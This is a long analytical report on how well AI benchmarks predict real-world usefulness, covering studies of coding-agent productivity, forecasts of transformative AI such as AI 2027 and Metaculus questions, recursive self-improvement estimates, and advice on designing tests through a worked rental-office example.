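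Even that figure is uncertain. Two other methods, which compared AI users only with people who hadn't started yet, gave average gains of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He and his colleagues think these methods understate the effect because it grew over time. All the comparisons also treat anything that helped the whole company at once as a background change, even a better AI model.

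The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests that developers did not respond to the public target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. But conditions were unusually favourable, since the company set no limit on AI use and its monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months.

The downside was a heavier load on code reviewers, who each had to handle about twice as many pull requests. The share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. People also commented on far fewer pull requests.

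The company didn't have to undo a larger share of its changes, which is some evidence that quality didn't fall sharply. But that measure would miss slower damage, such as code that nobody at the company understands.

### From code written to software used

Merging a pull request is only one step toward a finished product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site that hosts software projects. They compared developers who had started using an AI tool with others who had been similarly active exactly a year earlier. They didn't use current non-users because some might have been using AI privately.

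The table shows the increases about five to seven months after developers adopted each kind of tool. A commit is a saved set of changes, and a release is a version packaged for users.

| Measure | Autocomplete (2022) | Agents working alongside a developer (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% |
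| Releases | 10% | 20% |

Demirer and colleagues add these effects to that of agents that work on their own. Their main result is that commits rose by 180% and releases by 30%. But the 180% includes commits by those agents, which can't release software. Without those commits the increase is about 140%, which is fairer to compare with the 30%.

Some of the measured gain may also arise because developers adopt tools when they are about to be busy. Demirer and colleagues checked this with Docker, a non-AI tool for packaging software. Commits rose by 23% after developers adopted it, far less than the rise with AI agents.

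These results are compatible with those of He and colleagues. Pull requests rose by 65% with agents on GitHub and by 46% in the main estimate for the company. These figures are reasonably close for such different settings. The smaller gain on GitHub was at the release stage, which He and colleagues didn't measure.

The gap was even wider in the market, where Demirer and colleagues found a broad increase in new apps from mid-2025, though its size varied across the four marketplaces they studied. Total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of them. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them. The data also leave out software that companies write for their own use, where more code could be valuable without reaching an app store.

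Counts of code are therefore hard to interpret. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that this implies coding agents have more than doubled researchers' total output, if each line is as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagree. The GitHub developers using agents also produced about eight times as many lines, but only 20% more releases. That ratio may not apply to Anthropic's researchers, who do different work, but the comparison shows how much Kwa's estimate depends on the quality and concision of the code.

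### Telling the causes apart

The studies differ in which explanations for a shortfall they can test:

| Study | AI weaker than tests suggest | Limits elsewhere in the work | Slow adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's reviews of AI code | Tests this directly | Rules this out | Rules this out |
| METR's trials | Can't separate | Can't separate | Mostly rules this out |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Tests this directly | Rules this out | Rules this out |
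| He and colleagues | Has only rough checks | Shows it in code review | Measures this |
| Demirer and colleagues | Can't separate | Can't separate | Mostly rules this out |

METR's code reviews give the clearest evidence that a test overstated ability, because they compare two judgements of the same work. Kirgis and colleagues had no matching benchmark score, but their agents failed at whole projects even though no human bottleneck held them back. Both studies leave out the help that people normally give AI, so they can't show how much the weaknesses matter in a team. None of the five studies used a model newer than GPT-5.6 Sol, and GPT-6 Astra might do better.

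Everyone in the AI group on GitHub had adopted an AI tool, so low adoption can't explain why their commits rose more than their releases. The extra commits may contain less useful work, testing and launching software may take as long as before, or both. In *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Eastwood quotes Demirer as saying that some bottlenecks are "truly technical and mechanical tasks" that people have to do because AI does them badly. Such a bottleneck is also a weakness in the AI, but a coding benchmark wouldn't reveal it.

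The evidence on slow adoption is mixed. At the company, output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept rising as they used it more. This suggests to He and colleagues that the benefits take time and that short studies miss most of them. Demirer and colleagues instead attribute the growing gains mainly to better models. Among early users of Claude Code, the effect shrank at first, then rose sharply after Claude Opus 4.5 came out in late November 2025.

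Neither side has strong evidence. The GitHub data cover only about a month after that release. He and colleagues couldn't separate the effects of new models from those of growing use, and a made-up release date seemed to matter as much as the real ones. If practice is the main cause, existing models will become more useful as people learn to work with them, but if it's better models, the gains will depend more on further technical progress.

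### When a low score hides usefulness

An AI system can be useful without finishing a job alone. In METR's August 2025 study, none of the 15 solutions was ready to use, so the model would have scored zero on a strict test. But METR estimated that fixing a solution would take 42 minutes on average, while maintainers took 78 minutes to do a typical task themselves.

As with GDPval, the time saved depends on how long checking takes. If reading the code and finding its faults takes 15 minutes, the developer saves 21 minutes per task. If it takes 50 minutes, the developer loses 14, and the job takes 18% longer with AI than without. The 15 and 50 minutes are illustrative, but they show how a model with a score of zero could either help people or slow them down.

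AI can also help people do work they would otherwise have left to others. At the company with the doubling target, managers gained the most of any group, with about 86% more pull requests after they adopted AI. He and colleagues think that AI let managers who had written little code contribute more. A test that compares AI with an expert programmer would miss this benefit, because these managers probably would not have written the code without AI.

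Epoch AI looked for unusually large productivity gains in the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. It asked three AI models how long an experienced engineer would need to reproduce each of 7,524 merged pull requests without AI. On a small but growing share of days, a single contributor's merged work would have taken more than 24 hours. These times are AI estimates, not measurements, and work merged on one day may have taken several days. They still suggest that gains on particular days can be much larger than the average.

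## Forecasts of transformative AI built on test results

Most forecasters want to know about models that don't exist yet, which studies of AI in use don't cover. Some choose a list of tests and predict when AI will pass them all. Others extend a trend in test scores, sometimes adding time for whatever the tests leave out. A few set the scores aside and ask how hard the work is. The dates of some of these forecasts have now passed, so they can be compared with what happened.

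### Defining the event by a list of tests

Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events, has asked since January 2020 when the first "weakly general AI system" will appear. Under the rules of Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), a single system must do four things:

- pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Prize's silver award, by chatting so naturally that judges take it for a person
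- answer Winograd schemas, which are questions such as what "it" refers to in "the jug didn't fit in the box because it was too tall"
- match the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics part of the SAT, a US college admissions test, after training on fewer than ten SAT exams
- learn the old Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and explore all 24 rooms, with less than 100 hours of play

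The system must also be able to explain its reasoning on one task or report its progress on another, so that four specialised programs bundled together would not qualify.

Ethan Mollick thought in February 2026 that AI had met every criterion except the Atari game, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). But he credited the three successes to three different models, and the question requires a single model to meet all the criteria. A model trained on much of the internet has probably seen more than ten SAT exams, so a strict judge might also reject the mathematics result.

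The median forecast has moved back and forth:

| When Metaculus showed the forecast | Median date for weakly general AI |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | October 2027 |
| July 2025 | May 2027 |
| August 2025 | April 2027 |
| October 2025 | October 2027 |
| July 2026 | August 2028 |

*Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, a page on a prediction market, recorded an older median forecast of 18 October 2025, which has already passed.

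Between August 2025 and July 2026, the expected date moved 16 months further away, although AI improved quickly on almost every other measure. One likely reason is that developers have little to gain from training a general model on an old video game under these conditions. If so, the date partly depends on whether anyone chooses to do it.

Some forecasters have complained that readers treat this question as a forecast of transformative AI. The criteria don't require the system to do a job. A company could settle the question by training an existing model specially for the four tasks, without any effect on the economy. A model could also take over most of a country's bookkeeping and leave the question open because nobody had tested it on the game. The narrow criteria make the question easier to settle than "When will AI transform the economy?", but readers have to remember that it covers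 only the four tasks.

### Extending a trend

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes how AI might take over coding and then AI research at a leading company, and reach superintelligence in 2027. It attracted a very large audience, partly because it came with forecasting models. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimated when a company would have a "superhuman coder", which they define as a system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, 30 times as fast, and cheaply enough for the company to run 30 agents for every human engineer.

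Their simpler method extrapolates METR's time horizon. They started with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, and assumed the horizon would double every 4.5 months. Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of about 1.5 months of work. Lifland chose ten years. He thought six months would be enough on real work timed against the best engineers, but he raised the figure because METR's tasks are tidier and its testers less expert.

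They also gave a 40 to 45% chance that progress would speed up, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before. The table shows how much difference this makes. It starts in March 2025 and leaves out their smaller adjustments and any speed-up from AI helping with research.

| Horizon needed | Doublings | Date if every doubling takes 4.5 months | Date if each doubling is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
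| 1.5 months | 10 | December 2028 | August 2027 |
| 10 years | 16 | April 2031 | April 2028 |
| Any length at all | No limit | – | By December 2028 |

The last row follows from the assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Doubling times of 4.5 months, 4.05 months, 3.65 months and so on never add up to more than 45 months, however many there are. On this curve, changing the target or the starting point has little effect on the forecast date. One reader changed the starting horizon in the published code from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the most likely date was still in 2026.

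In May 2025 Lifland changed the model so that progress was less likely to speed up early and more likely to speed up at longer horizons. He also gave more weight to research getting harder, which made the biggest difference. His median forecast from this method moved from August 2027 to February 2029.

So far, growth on METR's own tasks has been faster than either curve. Claude Mythos Preview, which came about a year after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had an 80% horizon of roughly four hours. That is four doublings, compared with about three at most on the two curves. METR changed its tasks in between, so the comparison is rough, but people who expected this trend to fade within a year were wrong.

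A forecaster who extrapolates from software tasks to the economy also has to assume that the trend holds for other kinds of work. *Where's my ten minute AGI?* (Ho, 2025) illustrates the risk with a calculation by Tamay Besiroglu, which suggests that if researchers had measured time horizons in chess, AI would have reached hours or days in the early 1990s and would be at decades now. The conversion from chess ratings to time is speculative, but chess programs did keep improving for decades, with almost no bearing on other work.

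There is more reason to generalise from language models than from chess programs, because one language model can write code, summarise a contract and answer questions about medicine. METR has also found exponential growth in fields other than software, though from much lower starting points. But Ho points out that when the best models succeeded half the time on software tasks that took people about an hour, they scored a little over 40% on simple computer tasks that took people about two minutes. He therefore trusts METR's doubling time more than its figure for what AI can do at any given moment.

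### Adding time for what the test leaves out

Lifland and Jurkovic preferred another method, which they call "benchmarks and gaps". They start with a benchmark that AI will probably saturate soon, list the abilities a system could still lack at that point, and estimate how long developers would need to add each one.

Lifland and Jurkovic used five of the seven tasks in RE-Bench, METR's benchmark for AI research engineering. They counted it as saturated at a score of 1.5, roughly what they thought the best human could reach in eight hours. The best AI score at the time was about 0.6. They fitted an S-shaped curve to past scores, and the curve reached 1.5 during 2026.

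They then estimated the gaps between a system that saturates RE-Bench and a superhuman coder. Professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch made their own estimates. The table gives the medians in months, at the rate of progress in 2024:

| What the system must also manage | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that take a person about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Very large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
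| Vague goals, with no tests provided | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| A company's own specialised work | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Much lower cost and higher speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything missing from this list | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

Simply adding the medians gives about 43 months for Lifland, 33 for Jurkovic and 75 for FutureSearch. They disagree most about vague goals. On RE-Bench, an agent can check its score at any time, and AI agents did so 25 to 37 times an hour, while human experts did so 3.4 times. FutureSearch expected AI to match people in this respect by the time it reached this gap, but doubted that it would soon plan as well as a person without easy feedback, and noted that it would have to satisfy dozens of people whose goals are unclear and keep changing. Jurkovic looked at METR's messier tasks, where the best models were 7 to 15 months behind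 their results on tidier tasks, and expected a system that could handle month-long projects to have already solved much of the problem.

Finally, they turned these months into calendar time. They assumed that AI would increasingly speed up research as the gaps closed, until a superhuman coder made algorithmic progress 5.5 times (Jurkovic) or 8.5 times (Lifland) as fast. They also subtracted a little time because companies have better models internally than they release. The median dates were 2027 for Jurkovic, 2028 for Lifland and 2032 for FutureSearch. Lifland's May 2025 revision moved his median to March 2030.

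This part of the calculation contained a bug, which they disclosed in December 2025. If AI speeds up algorithmic progress by a factor of 1.1 at the start and 8.5 at the end, the factor halfway through should have been 1.87, but the code used 3.06. The error made the median date about nine months too early.

A more basic criticism is that the benchmark has very little effect on the "benchmarks and gaps" forecast. The curve fitted to RE-Bench depends on the highest score AI could ever reach, which the forecasters guessed was about 2.0. If the real limit were 1.4, AI would never reach 1.5. The simulation also didn't use the curve's date directly. Lifland entered his own range, from September 2025 to January 2031, which is far wider than the curve suggests. The result depends mainly on a series of judgements about gaps, most of which nobody has measured.

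Critics also point out that people are bad at making such lists, because new gaps tend to appear once AI has closed the old ones. The last row of the table is an allowance for these new gaps. FutureSearch's allowance is nearly five times Jurkovic's, and RE-Bench scores can't show which is better.

Even so, the method improves on simple extrapolation because anyone who finds three months implausible for vague goals can change that number and see how the date changes. Lifland and Jurkovic have added a disclaimer that the forecast relies heavily on intuition.

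### How AI 2027 has fared

The AI Futures Project has graded the many specific predictions its scenario made for 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that measurable progress ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. The group thought most of the scenario's descriptions of what AI would be like seemed accurate, such as agents that were impressive but unreliable.

The 65% figure depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions concern computing power, so the group first averaged within each category, which gave between 58% and 66%. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%. In a 2026 update, the group put the pace at about 70 to 90%.

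If 65% were right and stayed constant, the scenario's rapid advance from automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. The group also expects growth in computing power and staff to slow, which would delay it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

A detailed forecast came this close, which is encouraging for the method. But 2025 was easy to forecast because the scenario had barely departed from existing trends by then. Its events in 2027 depend on how much AI speeds up AI research, and the group found that this speed-up was behind schedule. The group had lowered its estimate for early 2025 so much that its estimate for the end of the year was about the same as the scenario's starting value. A forecaster could be right about revenue and computing power throughout and still be badly wrong about later events that depend on the speed-up.

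### Starting from the difficulty of the work

All of these forecasts start from what AI can do now. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argues that current abilities are a poor guide beyond a few years. He accepts that extending trends is often the best way to predict progress on tasks AI can already do to some extent. But he expects most of AI's economic value to come from tasks it can't yet do at all, which have no trend to extend.

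His best evidence is a table that the AI researcher Andrew Ng published in 2016 to show what AI could and couldn't do. The table omits programming, mathematics, image generation and answering questions about a text, which were among the most prominent uses of AI nine years later. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne assumed in an influential 2013 economics paper that computers could only do tasks for which a programmer could write down the rules, but deep learning soon made that assumption obsolete.

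Erdil applies the same criticism to an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will raise economic output by only about 0.7% over ten years. The reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Language models could affect about 20% of work in the US, measured by wages.
2. Automation would be worth the cost for about 23% of that, or 4.6% of all work.
3. It would reduce the cost of those tasks by about 15%, which is a productivity gain of 17.6%.
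4. 4.6% × 17.6% is about 0.8%, close to Acemoglu's figure.

Erdil considers this reasonable for slightly better versions of existing language models, but he objects to keeping the list of tasks fixed for ten years. If AI could do 60% of work and 80% of that were worth automating, the same formula would give about 8.4%, even if the savings per task stayed the same.

Erdil instead starts from the human brain, which shows that a machine of a certain size can learn any human task. By his estimate, a brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, or about 10^24 by the age of 30. Developers first used more than that to train a single model around 2023, but they lack a learning method as good as the brain's.

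Evolution found that method with at most 10^45 operations, while people have so far used between 10^26 and 10^30 on AI. Erdil assumes that each tenfold increase in this range is equally likely to be the one that succeeds. He expects a thousandfold increase by 2030, which is three of the remaining 15 to 19 steps and gives a 16 to 20% chance of success. He halves the 20% figure to 10% because the model may be wrong. He thinks the true chance of human-level AI by 2030 is well above 10%, because developers could make up for a worse method with more computing power.

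The precise number deserves little weight, because nobody knows whether each tenfold increase is equally likely to succeed, and training language models isn't much like evolution's search for a brain. The calculation is more useful as a reason not to treat the chance as almost zero just because current systems fail a test.

Erdil's comparison of the two methods is also a little unfair. He picked examples in which extrapolation failed, while the best-known forecast based on the brain, Ray Kurzweil's 1999 prediction of human-level AI in 2029, can't be checked yet. Erdil's expectation that scientific reasoning would be easier for AI than perception and movement has held up well so far. Models have since done far better at research mathematics than at looking at a screen and clicking on the right things.

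### What the remaining work does to the gains

Suppose AI learns to do the tasks that take up 70% of the hours in a job, instantly and at no cost, and the other 30% take as long as before. A person who works 40 hours a week then needs 12 hours to produce what used to take the whole week. Output per worker can therefore rise to at most 40 ÷ 12, or about 3.3 times its old level. A better or faster model raises this limit only if it can do some of the work in the remaining 12 hours.

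| Share of hours AI does instantly | Highest possible output per worker |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times |
| 70% | 3.3 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

The real gain is usually smaller. If the worker needs another four hours to check what the AI has done, the limit falls from 3.3 times to 2.5 times. Customers also may not want 3.3 times as much of the product, in which case the employer will probably cut staff or hours instead.

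A model that can do most of the tasks in a job may increase output only modestly. But the limit on output rises faster and faster as AI takes over the remaining tasks, so modest effects today don't show that the effects will stay modest.

The remaining 30% often consists of information that a test would supply. Ho went through his own emails to see why AI wasn't answering them. Models can write good emails in seconds, but they lacked information about what he had discussed with people in person and which opportunities interested him. Providing it might mean recording his conversations, which would raise privacy and security problems.

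In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish between inventing AI methods, turning them into products, getting people to use the products, and reorganising work around them. Invention can be fast, but the later stages depend on how quickly people learn, companies change and regulators become satisfied that a system is safe. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little at first. The large gains came decades later, after owners had redesigned their buildings and the way people worked in them.

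Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are. They expect it to change the economy a great deal, but over decades. On this view, even a perfect score on a realistic test would be little help in predicting when that change will come, because the test covers only the fast part of the process.

There is good evidence that AI is slow to affect firms' productivity and employment. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had had no effect on either at their firm over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected a productivity gain of only 1.4% over the next three years.

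But electricity may be too pessimistic a comparison for work that people already do on computers, because a company can start using a new model without rebuilding anything. The speed of adoption probably does determine how quickly AI changes hospitals and courts, but adoption in software has sometimes been very fast. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had more than $500 million in annualized revenue by September 2025, after its use had grown more than tenfold in three months.

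### If the job is AI research

An AI that is good only at AI research could still transform the economy. The day a new model is ready, an AI company can use it to build a better one. Its own staff understand the work, and the company doesn't have to wait for hospitals or courts to adopt anything. The better model then does the research even better. Failing at sales or plumbing wouldn't matter at this stage, because the company could use its improved systems to develop the missing abilities.

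Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* forecasts that within a year or two, each leading company's effective workforce will grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands of workers, nearly all of them AI systems. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. In its simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead to a singularity (growth without limit in a finite time) within six years. Bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation spreads to new tasks quickly enough.

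If this argument is right, an average across many kinds of work is the wrong measure to track, because a forecaster could correctly find that AI fails at most jobs and still miss the one success that matters.

The weak point is whether each improvement leads to another one at least as large. Cunningham and colleagues call this condition "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that AI progress keeps speeding up without any more people or computing power. They multiply three quantities:

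strength of the loop = return to research × effect of better AI on research effort × effect of better algorithms on AI

Progress accelerates by itself if the result is above 1, but if it is below 1, each round is smaller than the last and the effect fades.

They estimate the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They measure how good AI is with the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which a 1% improvement in algorithms raises a model's score by about 0.065 points. An estimate is missing for how much each additional point adds to research effort. It would have to add about 15% for the loop to reach 1.

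Their rough estimate of the actual figure is a 9% gain in productivity per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's staff reported in a survey that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points compounds to about 9% per point.

At 9%, a 1% improvement in algorithms would lead to about 0.6% more research effort, which would improve algorithms by a further 0.6%. The next improvement would be about 0.3%, and later ones would keep shrinking. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback loops aren't yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, but seem to be getting stronger.

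The margin is thin compared with the uncertainty. They think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, which would make the loop weaker. But the 9% is an average over a period in which AI probably gave researchers little help at first. If most of the gain came with the later half of those 16 points, each recent point has been worth more:

| Total gain in research productivity | Gain per point if spread over 16 points | Gain per point if it all came in the last 8 |
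|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4% | 9% |
| 4 times | 9% | 19% |

Only the bottom-right figure is above 15%. The threshold could also be wrong. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate that has algorithms improving tenfold a year instead of threefold, which would lower the threshold to about 7% if nothing else changed. If research effort has been growing faster than they assume, which is likely now that companies run so many agents, the threshold would be higher than 15%.

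A 2026 METR note by two of the paper's authors calls the calibration "very loose" and says they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The paper's result is best taken as evidence that such an acceleration has not already begun, and as weak evidence about the next few years.

An acceleration could also be limited in the same way as the 70% job. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cut that process's computing needs to zero, training would become only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" of this kind, in which progress speeds up until the part that AI can't improve slows it down. Experiments may be such a part, because even a brilliant researcher needs computing power to run them. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts so much friction of this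 sort that progress will look closer to linear than exponential.

Cunningham and colleagues also separate the abilities that improve AI research from the broader ones that most of the economy needs. AI might become extremely good at tasks with a clear score, such as making code run faster, while improving much more slowly at work where nobody can check the result quickly. They think this narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. But a narrow system might, for instance, discover how to make models learn from far fewer examples, which could quickly help with everything else.

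Evidence about whether AI has the necessary research skills is mixed. Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with those of its human researchers, and Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025. But the agents that spent six days on unpublished research questions handled the engineering well and still wrote papers that the original authors rejected. If only engineering improves, choosing what to work on may limit progress.

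Trends in test scores may not reveal when AI starts to amplify its own progress. According to *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), this can start before any acceleration is visible, and progress can be fast without it. To tell whether it is happening, forecasters would need data from inside AI companies, such as how much more research a team gets done when it switches to a better model.

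### Forecasts that proved too slow and too fast

Forecasters have made large errors in both directions, sometimes in the same survey:

| Forecast | Expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute tournament, 2022 | AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030 (experts) or 2035 (superforecasters) | AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025 |
| AI Digest survey for 2025 | Combined revenue of leading AI companies | About twice the forecast |
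| AI Digest survey for 2025 | 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025 | 81% |
| *AI 2027* | 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Earlier Metaculus median | Weakly general AI by October 2025 | Still open in July 2026 |

The Forecasting Research Institute studies how well people predict events. Superforecasters are people with an excellent record in earlier forecasting tournaments, but here their forecasts were further from the actual results than the subject experts' were. One possible reason is that they assumed slow change, which works well for most questions about politics or economics but badly for AI benchmarks.

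Participants in the AI Digest survey, which Epoch AI helped to analyse, were too optimistic about a coding benchmark and too pessimistic about revenue. By these two measures, economic effects ran ahead of benchmarks in 2025, the opposite of what people often assume.

Flaws in SWE-bench Verified may partly explain why models scored below forecasts on it. OpenAI later audited 138 of its 500 problems, the ones models often failed, and found that at least 59% (about 82 problems) had checks that reject correct solutions. A model that solved every problem correctly might therefore have scored only about 84%, below the forecasts of 85% and 88%.

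In April and May 2026, a newer panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute forecast the arrival of AGI, defined as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median participant gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming AGI arrives by then, the median forecast was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Based on recent benchmark results, the institute thinks the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

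That is a good reason to expect their benchmark forecasts to be too slow, but a weaker reason to bring the 2050 date forward by the same amount. Someone can underestimate how soon AI will win a mathematics contest and still be right about how long it will take to outdo the best professionals in every office job, since the last few occupations could easily take longer than the first hundred.

Forecasts about AI research itself are further apart. In August 2025, superforecasters gave a median chance of 8%, and experts 20%, that the growth rate of effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) would triple by 2029. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system will be able to build its own successor without help. These events are different, since a system could build a successor without tripling the pace of progress.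 But much of the gap probably comes from disagreement about whether research will run into bottlenecks, which no public benchmark yet measures.

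## How to design tests that reveal gaps in generality

A test can't settle an argument about a bottleneck unless it includes that bottleneck. Even then, the result depends on how the test's makers choose the tasks, whom they compare the AI with and what they report.

Suppose a company that manages rented flats wants to know whether an AI agent could do its office work. It builds a test with 20 tasks of each of ten types, including answering enquiries, drafting leases, recording rent and ordering repairs. The tenth type is settling disputes over deposits. The agent has to compare photographs from the start and end of a tenancy, read the lease and decide how much to return. It completes 95% of the tasks in each of the first nine types and 10% of the disputes.

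The agent's average of 86.5% greatly overstates how often it can handle a whole tenancy that ends in a dispute, which needs one task of each type. If failures are independent, the agent's chance of completing all ten without an error is 0.95⁹ × 0.10, or about 6%. Even if they aren't independent, the chance can't be higher than 10%, because the agent fails 90% of disputes.

### Decide what the score has to support

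The claim that an agent can draft a correct lease from a completed form is fairly easy to test. Showing that it can run a company's office takes evidence about many more tasks, and about what happens when they interrupt each other. A company that writes down its claim before testing can check whether the test tasks would support it.

*Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) proposes that test makers fill in a one-page record of the kind of work the test represents, the conditions (such as files, tools and the agent's role), what the finished work must contain for the next person to use it, and which parts of it the score covers.

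Comparing the last two entries shows what the score leaves out. If the instructions or the benchmark's own claims require something the score doesn't check, there is an "evaluation gap", and the maker should add a check or narrow the claim. If the requirement comes only from the wider job, it is a "scope boundary". The score is still valid for the original claim, but people shouldn't use it as evidence about the wider job.

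For example, the company's test has an evaluation gap if it doesn't check whether a lease states the right rent. Filing the signed lease is outside the scope of a drafting test, but it would matter if the company claimed to test the whole letting process.

Filling in the record still requires judgement. When two of the researchers separately completed it for three benchmarks, they fully agreed on 7 of the 12 entries. After they clarified the definitions, a third researcher fully agreed with the final version on 10 of the 12.

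### Include the work that is hard to mark

The company will be tempted to leave out the disputes because they are harder to grade. A program can check whether the agent recorded a rent payment, but people have to judge whether a deduction for a stained carpet was fair. Leaving out the disputes would remove the only evidence of a serious weakness, raising the agent's average to 95% and its estimated chance of handling a whole tenancy to 63%.

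Test designers can reduce the risk of leaving out work that is hard to test by listing the work before deciding how to score it. Hua and colleagues grouped more than 12,000 task descriptions from the O\*NET database into 18 activities that occur across many jobs. These include representing a client, coordinating people and responding to emergencies, all of which are harder to test than analysis or record-keeping. The list works well as a checklist, but the number of descriptions in each group doesn't show how much working time the activity takes.

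The company also needs to know how often each type of task comes up. If only one tenancy in ten ends in a dispute and the other nine tasks always occur, the agent would handle about 57% of all tenancies without an error. The 6% figure applies only to tenancies with a dispute, so using it for all tenancies would greatly underestimate the agent.

Within each type, the tasks should vary in difficulty and format. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., Google DeepMind, 2026) recommends this because quirks of a format can raise or lower scores for both people and AI. If every dispute in the test were a multiple-choice question, the company couldn't tell whether the agent would notice the stain without being given a list of possible problems.

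### Test people under the same conditions

The company doesn't yet know how well its own staff would do on disputes, so it can't tell whether the agent's 10% is as bad as it looks. Burnell and colleagues recommend giving people the same tasks, instructions, examples, answer format and tools as the AI. If staff could telephone a colleague and the agent couldn't, the difference in their scores would partly reflect that extra help.

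They suggest a representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school, which suits their purpose of comparing AI with human abilities in general. The company should instead test experienced letting staff, because the agent would do their work. A sample of the general public might draft leases badly and make the agent look better than it is.

Suppose the staff score 97% on the first nine types but only 60% on the disputes, some of which are hard for anyone to judge:

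| | First nine types | Disputes | Average | All ten tasks correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 95% | 10% | 86.5% | 6% |
| Staff | 97% | 60% | 93.3% | 46% |

The agent is only about 7 points behind the staff on average, but the staff are about seven times as likely to get all ten tasks right. Even the staff get at least one task wrong more than half the time, so it would be unfair to reject the agent just for falling short of 100%. The staff could probably correct many of their mistakes before a tenant noticed, so the company should also test how well each side recovers from errors.

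### Keep back tasks of a different kind

Developers may train on published tasks. One defence is to change the details each time the test is run. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (Roig, 2025) describes a test from the company Kamiwaza AI with 19 task templates. A program fills each template with random values 30 times and can also change the files the agent works with, so the agent can't pass by remembering an answer.

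Roig cites Narayanan and Kapoor's finding that GPT-4 could regularly solve easy programming problems published before 5 September 2021 but none published later, which suggests that it had memorised answers. In another study Roig cites, adding one irrelevant clause to mathematics questions lowered models' scores by up to 65%. This shows that models can depend on features of a question that shouldn't matter, though people can also be distracted by irrelevant information.

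Random values don't protect against training on the templates. An agent that has practised on thousands of computer-generated disputes about stained carpets may still fail when a tenant has repainted a room without permission. The private tasks should therefore include different kinds of dispute, leases from other landlords and unfamiliar software. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026) points out that hidden games prevent memorisation in ARC-AGI-3. Most of these games also work differently from the public ones.

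If an agent scores lower on the private tasks than on the public ones, it may have trained on the public ones, or the private ones may be harder. If staff who have seen neither set do equally well on both, a difference in difficulty is a less likely explanation. Burnell and colleagues also want an independent third party to audit the tasks and results, since outsiders can't inspect private tasks themselves.

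### Change one thing at a time

The company now knows that the agent fails at disputes, but not why. The disputes involve long files, unfamiliar leases and photographs, and any of these could be the cause. The company can make several versions of the same 20 disputes, each with one obstacle removed:

| What the company changes | Disputes settled correctly, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 |
| Someone picks out the relevant documents | 3 |
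| The agent gets the work in three short stages | 4 |
| The lease uses a standard, familiar wording | 2 |
| The agent gets a tool for enlarging images | 5 |
| Written descriptions replace the photographs | 16 |

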